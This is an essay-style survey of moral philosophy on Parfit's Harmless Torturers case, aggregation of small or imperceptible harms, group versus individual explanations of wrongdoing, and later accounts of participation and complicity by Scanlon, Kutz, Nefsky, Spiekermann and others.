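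C. S. Lewis had made a similar claim, using the example of two people with toothache in the same room. He argued that there is no such thing as a sum of suffering because no one suffers it. Parfit asked why Lewis did not also require someone to feel the whole sum at a single moment. A long illness would then be no worse than its worst instant.

Someone could accept that more people in pain means more pain but deny that the extra pain matters morally. Parfit pointed out that it would then be no worse for a million people to suffer than for one, which hardly anyone believes. A more moderate and popular view is that we should prevent one great harm rather than any number of much smaller ones.

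T. M. Scanlon defended a view of this kind in *What We Owe to Each Other* (1998). He held that an act is wrong if it violates principles that no one could reasonably reject, and that people may object to a principle only because of what it would mean for themselves or another single person. In his best-known example, Jones has had an accident in the transmitter room of a television station, and we can save him from an hour of severe pain only by interrupting the broadcast of a football match that many people are enjoying. Scanlon thought we should help Jones however many people are watching, because no viewer's objection is nearly as strong as his.

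Scanlon can condemn the Harmless Torturers without adding up harms to different people. A torturer who would lose his day's wages by refusing to press the button might have a stronger objection to a rule against pressing it than any one victim has to his pressing it. But Scanlon's test applies to principles, and Parfit explains in *Improving Scanlon's Contractualism* that the strength of someone's objection to a principle depends partly on the burdens he would bear if people accepted it. If all thousand torturers accepted a principle that let them press, every victim would end up in agony, so any one victim could reject it on his own behalf. Because this argument relies on what would happen if they all pressed, it doesn't support Parfit's claim about how much harm each of them does.

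Parfit also thought that Scanlon was wrong about why we shouldn't let Jones suffer. In Parfit's view, letting Jones suffer is wrong because it ignores how badly off he would be compared with everyone else, and we can take account of that while still adding up benefits and harms across people. Parfit imagined that Jack and many others will all die at 30 unless we treat them. We can help either Jack alone live to 70 or everyone, including Jack, live to 35. On the simplest version of Scanlon's view, we should give Jack his forty years, even if a million others would each lose five. Parfit thought this was clearly false, and that it would be better to give everyone the five years even if there were only six or seven others.

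The torture cases are more like Jack's case than Jones's. Suppose we can stop either one torturer from the Bad Old Days, sparing his victim a whole agony, or one of the Harmless Torturers, sparing each of his thousand victims a thousandth of an agony. All 1,001 victims will be in agony if we do nothing, and if every turn adds the same amount of pain, both choices prevent the same total. If relief matters more the worse off someone is, as Parfit believed, we should stop the Harmless Torturer, because all the relief would go to people who are still in almost the worst pain. Most people would find this very hard to believe, since stopping him makes no difference that anyone could notice, while stopping the other torturer frees a person from agony.

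### What happens when we repeat the choice

Parfit replies that we should not trust this intuition about very small amounts. In *Justifiability to each person* (2003), he considered the claim that we ought to give one person another year of life rather than give any number of people another minute each. As Chappell recounts the argument, Parfit asked what would happen if we made this choice once for each member of a community of about a million people.

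Everyone would gain one year. But if we had chosen the minutes every time, everyone would have gained a million minutes, or about 1.9 years. By repeatedly dismissing the minutes as trivial, we would have deprived every member of the community of about eleven months of life.

In his late talk, Parfit gave a version closer to the torturers' case. Each of a million people can save himself from an hour of pain by causing each of a million others to suffer for a millionth of a day, which is less than a tenth of a second. If they all do this, they save themselves a total of a million hours of pain but cause the others a million days of it.

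A defender of limited aggregation, who thinks that small harms count against a great one only if they are not too much smaller, can accept all of this. In the repeated case, each person loses most of a year and can object to that on their own behalf. The minutes have added up within a single life, which nobody doubted they could do. It does not follow that the minutes should outweigh the year when we face the choice only once, just as taking one sleeping pill may be fine even though taking fifty is not.

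But the extra minutes of life need not interact as the pills do. Chappell argues that if giving everyone a minute is worth the same however often we do it, the value of doing it once must equal the average value each time if we do it a million times. Since the minutes are better than the years over the whole series, they are better in each single choice. He notes that we have to imagine ordinary minutes in the course of people's lives, because extra minutes on a deathbed might be worth very little.

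The defender can still grant that the minutes produce the better outcome but deny that we ought to choose them. Parfit described this option in 1978, when he allowed that the urgency of people's moral claims might not match the badness of outcomes. But Van Gils argues, in a thesis on Scanlon's theory, that the Relevance View, the standard form of limited aggregation, works only when no more than two groups of people have competing claims. Philosophers who start from the standpoint of each individual also disagree about where it leads. Steuwer, in *One by one*, takes it to support scepticism about aggregation, while Zhang (2024), in *Individualist Theories and Interpersonal Aggregation*, uses it to justify aggregation.

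The defence of a one-off choice is of little use to the Harmless Torturers, because their case involves repetition. Every victim receives all thousand tiny harms, and every torturer knows this.

How much harm each torturer does also affects what we may do to stop him. Most people think we may kill a torturer to save his victim from agony. If a Harmless Torturer does just as much harm, it should be equally permissible to kill him. But whether this seems right depends on what others are doing. If he acts alone, each of his thousand victims suffers something they cannot notice, and killing him to prevent it seems far out of proportion. If 999 others are also pressing their buttons, he is helping to put a thousand people in agony, and it is much easier to believe that their defenders may kill him. Yet if each press adds the same amount of pain, killing him would spare each victim no more pain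 than if he were acting alone.

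## Whether each torturer is wrong because of what the group does

If it matters so much whether the other 999 are pressing their buttons, perhaps each torturer acts wrongly because of what they all do together. This is the group explanation. Parfit built it up from the case of the two people, here X and Y, who fire fatal shots at the same man at the same moment. By his own test for harm, (C6), neither of them harms the man, because he would have died anyway. Parfit kept the test and added a principle:

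- (C7) An act can be wrong even if it harms no one, because it belongs to a set of acts that do harm people when taken together.

X and Y act wrongly because they together kill the man.

To apply (C7), we need to know who belongs to the group. Imagine that X has tricked a man into drinking poison that will soon kill him painfully. Y can save someone else's life, but only by doing something that also kills the poisoned man, at once and without pain. Parfit thought that Y should do it, since this is no worse for the man. It is true that he would have lived if X and Y had both acted differently. But he would also have lived if X, Y and Fred Astaire had all acted differently, and nobody would count Astaire among the killers. Parfit therefore added a second principle:

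- (C8) The people who together harm someone are the smallest group who could have spared him the harm by all acting differently.

In the poisoning case this "group" is X alone. In the shooting it is X and Y.

### Why the principles do not fit the torturers

(C8) has a problem even in a simple case where five people stand on a platform and four would be heavy enough to raise the miners' lift. Any two of the five could have prevented the rescue by stepping off, so there are ten smallest groups instead of one. Parfit noticed that a further claim is needed to cover such cases.

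The torturers have the same problem if we accept (A), the premise that pain cannot get worse unless the victim could notice. If 999 of them had stayed at home, each instrument would have received a single turn, which by (A) would not have made anyone's pain worse. So the smallest group whose absence would have spared the victims has at most 999 members, and for each torturer there is a group of that size that does not include him.

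For the torturers themselves, Parfit offered a longer principle, (C12), which applies where it is worse if people suffer more. It implies that someone acts wrongly by doing something that each member of a group could do, if three conditions hold:

- The group will make other people suffer if enough of its members do it.
- The group will make these people suffer most if all its members do it.
- Each member knows this and believes that enough of them will do it.

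Someone who accepts (A) can object that the victims do not suffer most if all thousand torturers press their buttons, because their pain would be just as bad if one abstained. Parfit raised this objection himself and replied that he would have to qualify (C12) "in a complicated way", without saying how.

The qualification is hard to supply. If "suffer most" means only that no other outcome would be worse for the victims, then a man who presses a button connected to nothing, alongside the thousand torturers, also meets the condition. Parfit wanted to exclude people like him. In one version of the water-cart case, the cart is already full when another altruist turns up, so adding his pint would only send a pint down the drain. Parfit concluded that nobody has a moral reason to join a group he believes to be too large, where a group is too large if the benefit would have been no smaller had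 one or more members stayed out. But if (A) is true, the original group of altruists is also too large, since any one of them could have kept his pint without making any of the wounded men worse off.

*Small Impacts and Imperceptible Effects* (Spiekermann 2014) attributes to Bart Gruzalski and Michael Otsuka the objection that Parfit's solution relies on two incompatible claims. It requires a set of acts that does the most good or harm, but it also assumes that one act more or less makes no difference.

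### The Single Torturer

Parfit believed that pain can get worse without the sufferer noticing, so he could have avoided all this by relying on the individual explanation. He didn't, because of a case in which only one torturer turns up for work one morning. Through natural causes, the victims are already in fairly severe pain, about as bad as after five hundred turns of the switch. The torturer presses the button, which has the same effect as the five hundred and first turn on an ordinary day. He knows that no victim will notice, and that nobody else is adding to their pain.

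The Single Torturer adds as much total suffering as each of the Harmless Torturers does. If that total makes their acts wrong, he acts wrongly too. If he does nothing wrong, the total can't explain why their acts are wrong, and we have to appeal to what they do together.

Parfit was inclined to think that the Single Torturer acts wrongly. But he knew many people who thought that an unnoticeable effect cannot make an act wrong unless it is part of a set of effects that people can notice, and he did not find their view implausible. He therefore recommended the group explanation as the less controversial of the two.

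That is a reason to use an argument in public, but only a weak reason to think it is true. If Parfit was right about the Single Torturer, the individual explanation already accounts for what each Harmless Torturer does wrong, so we don't need to appeal to the group.

### Parfit's change of mind

According to Nefsky, Parfit (1986) admitted in *Comments* that his principles for picking out the group exclude acts that make no difference by themselves, which are the acts he wanted to include. Spiekermann adds that Parfit withdrew (C10), the counterpart of (C12) for benefits, in response to Gruzalski.

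Two years later, Parfit (1988) abandoned this approach in an unfinished draft, *What We Together Do*. He had called ignoring the effects of sets of acts the Second Mistake, but he now wrote that "the mistake was mine: we never need to appeal to these effects". A popular account in the New Statesman (2025) still gives the group explanation as Parfit's answer.

The draft distinguishes two senses of "right". An act is objectively right if it is what the agent ought to do given all the morally relevant facts, and subjectively right if it is what he ought to do given what he has reason to believe. Parfit illustrated the difference with ten miners trapped by rising water, who are equally likely to be in shaft A or shaft B. Closing the first floodgate saves all ten if they are in A and none if they are in B. Closing the second does the reverse. Closing the third saves nine wherever they are. The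 rescuers should close the third gate, although they can be certain that closing one of the others would save all ten. Parfit thought that subjective rightness should guide our decisions, and that blame should depend on whether an act is subjectively wrong.

He then returned to the two shooters, now holding that, in the objective sense, they acted wrongly together but neither did so individually. This is no more contradictory than saying that each of us is weak but together we are strong. In the book, he had mistakenly inferred that *each* acted wrongly from the fact that they did so together.

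Whether each shooter acted wrongly in the ordinary, subjective sense depends on what he had reason to believe:

- If neither knew about the other, each had reason to think that his shot would cost the man his life, so each acted wrongly.
- If they agreed in advance to shoot, each acted wrongly in making the agreement, because he made it likely that the other would fire.
- If there was no agreement, but there was some chance that the other would hold his fire, each should have held his own. Doing so could not make things worse and might have saved the man.
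- If there was no agreement and each was rightly certain that the other would shoot, Parfit could find fault only with their motives.

The last verdict is a drawback of the new view, because many people will feel that a man who shoots someone through the heart does wrong even if he is certain that another bullet is on its way.

Parfit treated the Harmless Torturers differently because he did not think their victims' suffering was overdetermined. He stipulated that every press of the button adds the same amount of pain. Each torturer would therefore have made the outcome better by not pressing, so the individual explanation applies directly.

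He also strengthened his case against the Single Torturer by replacing him with a torturer's innocent nephew, who is offered a turn at the machines during a holiday. His uncle reassures him that nobody else is at work and that the machines are half primed only because of a flash of lightning. The nephew is acting with other people if his uncle is lying and the uncle's colleagues primed the machines, but alone if his uncle is telling the truth. The victims feel the same either way, and Parfit could not see how the objection to pressing the button could depend on which story was true. Similarly, an altruist's reason to add his pint should not depend on whether the water already in the cart came from other altruists or from a gutter.

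In his notes for a missing section of the draft, Parfit gives two further reasons for preferring the individual explanation. First, when we decide who belongs to a harmful group, we have to count only people whose acts have real, if imperceptible, effects. Second, we have to ask how much difference each member's own act makes to decide how strong his reason is. So the group explanation depends on the individual explanation it was supposed to replace.

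Parfit still saw a practical use for considering what the group does. A Los Angeles driver who doesn't repair his exhaust purifier may find it hard to feel that he is seriously harming any one person. It may help him to remember that he is one of a group who together do great harm. Parfit also allowed that the Harmless Torturers might deserve less blame than they did in the Bad Old Days, even though their acts are just as bad, because some new recruits might have refused to inflict all of one victim's pain themselves.

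None of this helps someone who accepts (A). Parfit mentioned the doubt about imperceptible pain and set it aside. Yet on (A) the torturers' position is stranger than the shooters', because each shooter's bullet would have mattered if the other man had missed. If no turn ever makes a victim's pain worse, a torturer's press is harmless however many other torturers take part, so he runs no risk of doing harm if he misjudges what they will do.

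Even without (A), we probably need to look beyond single acts in some cases. Venkatesh (2023), in *Inefficacy, Pre-emption and Structural Injustice*, discusses Bernard Williams's example of George, a chemist offered a job developing chemical weapons. If he turns it down, someone else will take it and do equivalent work. So although the job may do enormous harm, George adds none by taking it. If replacements were waiting to take over from the torturers, each torturer could likewise say that he adds no harm, however much each turn hurts.

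### Taking part on purpose

One way to repair the group explanation is to say more about what joining a group involves. In *Complicity* (2000), Christopher Kutz argued that people act together when each intends to do his part in a shared project, and that each is then accountable for what they all do, whatever difference he makes. His main example is the Allied bombing of Dresden in 1945, which involved more than a thousand planes and eight thousand crew. The firestorm would have destroyed the city even if any one of them had not taken part, but Kutz thought every airman who intentionally took part was accountable for it.

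On Kutz's account, someone can be accountable for a harm without having done wrong. Suppose you and I go for a picnic, and while I fetch the drinks you spread the blanket over a flower bed and ruin it. I may owe the gardener an apology because it was our picnic, but I did nothing wrong. Nefsky asks why a torturer's position is any worse if his own act makes no difference. Kutz's defender can answer that the torturer, unlike me at the picnic, knows that the project will do harm, but the torturer also knows that it will do exactly as much harm without him.

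The torturers also may not share a project. In Nefsky's version, each could turn the dial for fifty dollars, intending only to earn money without harming anyone. Kutz's account better fits Parfit's torturers, who come to work at the same place every morning, but it mostly doesn't fit motorists and fishermen. Gunnemyr considers Brian Lawson's proposal to drop the requirement of a shared project and require only that a person knowingly contributes to the harm. He replies that nobody can knowingly contribute without contributing, and the original question is whether one turn contributes anything.

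Nefsky calls this the superfluity problem. She imagines a group pushing a car uphill. One of them, Small, has the muscles of a two-year-old, and his pushing neither speeds up the car nor makes the others' work easier. It makes little sense to tell Small that he must push in order to do his part. Likewise, if one more pint gives the wounded men no relief, adding it doesn't seem like doing one's part to relieve them.

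Even if doing one's part can mean expressing support, that doesn't give an altruist a reason to pour his water into the cart. He could express support just as well by keeping the water and wearing a T-shirt with a slogan about the rescue.

### Adding to the current

Wieland and van Oeveren tried to avoid both difficulties in *Participation and Superfluity* (2020). On their view, you participate in causing a harm if you add to the physical quantity that causes it, such as the current in the victim's body, and enough other people add to it too. You don't need any particular intention. They hold that you have a reason not to participate in groups that harm people and to participate in groups that benefit them. Every Harmless Torturer adds to the current, even if (A) is true.

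Nefsky (2023), in *Participation, Collective Impact, and Your Instrumental Significance*, answers with cases in which adding to the quantity is clearly pointless. In one, two starving hikers reach a vending machine that sells granola bars for four dollars each and gives no change. One passer-by has five dollars, another has ten, and a third has only a quarter. The first two can buy three bars between them, and adding the quarter cannot buy a fourth. By Wieland and van Oeveren's definition, the third person would join the rescue by putting in her quarter, but she has no moral reason to do so.

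Nefsky gives a parallel case for harm. Villains are flooding a canal to drown a man who cannot swim, and you jump in to save him. Your body raises the water by a tiny, harmless amount. It would be absurd to say that this makes you one of the people drowning him, or gives you even a slight reason to stay on the bank.

A defender could say that these examples are unfair because the quarter and the swimmer's body are unlike the contributions that produce the result, whereas all the torturers make the same contribution. Nefsky accepts that this matters. She thinks that if thousands of people like Small could get a car uphill together, each would have a reason to push. But in her view that is because each push could then help, and the mere fact of having added something does not explain how it could help.

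She also objects that if adding to the water in the cart is all that counts, an altruist can participate by adding one drop and drinking the rest of his pint. If everyone did that, the wounded men would stay thirsty.

### Helping without making a difference

Nefsky proposes that an act can help to bring about an outcome without making the difference between its happening and not happening. An extra pint can be progress towards relieving the men's thirst, even if one more pint never makes them feel better, however much water they already have. Gunnemyr similarly holds that flipping a switch is one of the causes of the victim's pain and brings that pain closer to happening, provided that the pain was possible but not inevitable.

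This answer seems promising for someone who accepts (A), although it requires that an act can be progress towards agony even if it would leave the victim no worse off however many others acted. It also works best while the outcome is still uncertain. Nefsky compares the ordinary water-cart case with one in which a reliable machine will fill the cart whatever the altruists do. She thinks that they have more reason to pour in the ordinary case, and that participation views cannot explain why. Wieland later revised his view so that the reason to act grows stronger the more certain it is that the group will bring about the result. Nefsky points out that this makes the reason to pour strongest when the machine has made pouring unnecessary.

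Spiekermann also makes the openness of the outcome central. He sets out the problem as four claims, each plausible by itself:

- Direct Act Consequences: whether an act is wrong depends only on the consequences of that act, with everyone else's acts held fixed.
- Experienced Harm: an act is wrong only if its consequences include harm, or expected harm, that someone experiences.
- No Stepwise Harm: in some cases people together cause harm that the victim experiences, although no single contribution ever changes what he experiences.
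- Contribution is Wrong: any act that adds to the cause of the harm, such as the voltage, is wrong.

In a case that fits No Stepwise Harm, one press of the button causes no experienced harm. The first two claims then imply that the press is not wrong, which contradicts the last claim. Kagan avoids the contradiction by denying that such cases exist, while Parfit gave up Direct Act Consequences by adopting (C7).

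Spiekermann also revises Direct Act Consequences, but he looks at small sets of acts within the group. Suppose the victim always notices two extra turns but never notices one. Each torturer then belongs to 999 pairs whose combined turns the victim would feel. If it is uncertain whether the other member of a pair will press, there is some chance that the pair will make a difference. Spiekermann counts this as expected harm that each torturer does together with others, and he thinks it makes pressing wrong.

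The harm in Spiekermann's account differs from expected harm in the usual sense. A customer who might be buying the 25th chicken might trigger an order by himself, but in Spiekermann's example the victim cannot feel the difference one torturer's press makes, whatever the other torturer does. Spiekermann acknowledges that he needs a "non-standard conception of consequences", but he only sketches one.

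Spiekermann's proposal also makes a torturer's guilt depend on how unreliable the other torturers are. If all the others have already pressed, or are certain to, no pair can make a difference, so Spiekermann concludes that the last torturer may press. For the same reason he thinks, against Parfit, that the Single Torturer does nothing wrong. Nefsky's intuition is that the last torturer has at least some moral reason not to turn the dial, even when the full harm is inevitable. She regards explaining that reason as a separate problem, like explaining why George should refuse his job. Parfit's 1988 view needs no separate explanation, because if every turn adds the same amount of pain, the last torturer hurts his victims as much as the first does.
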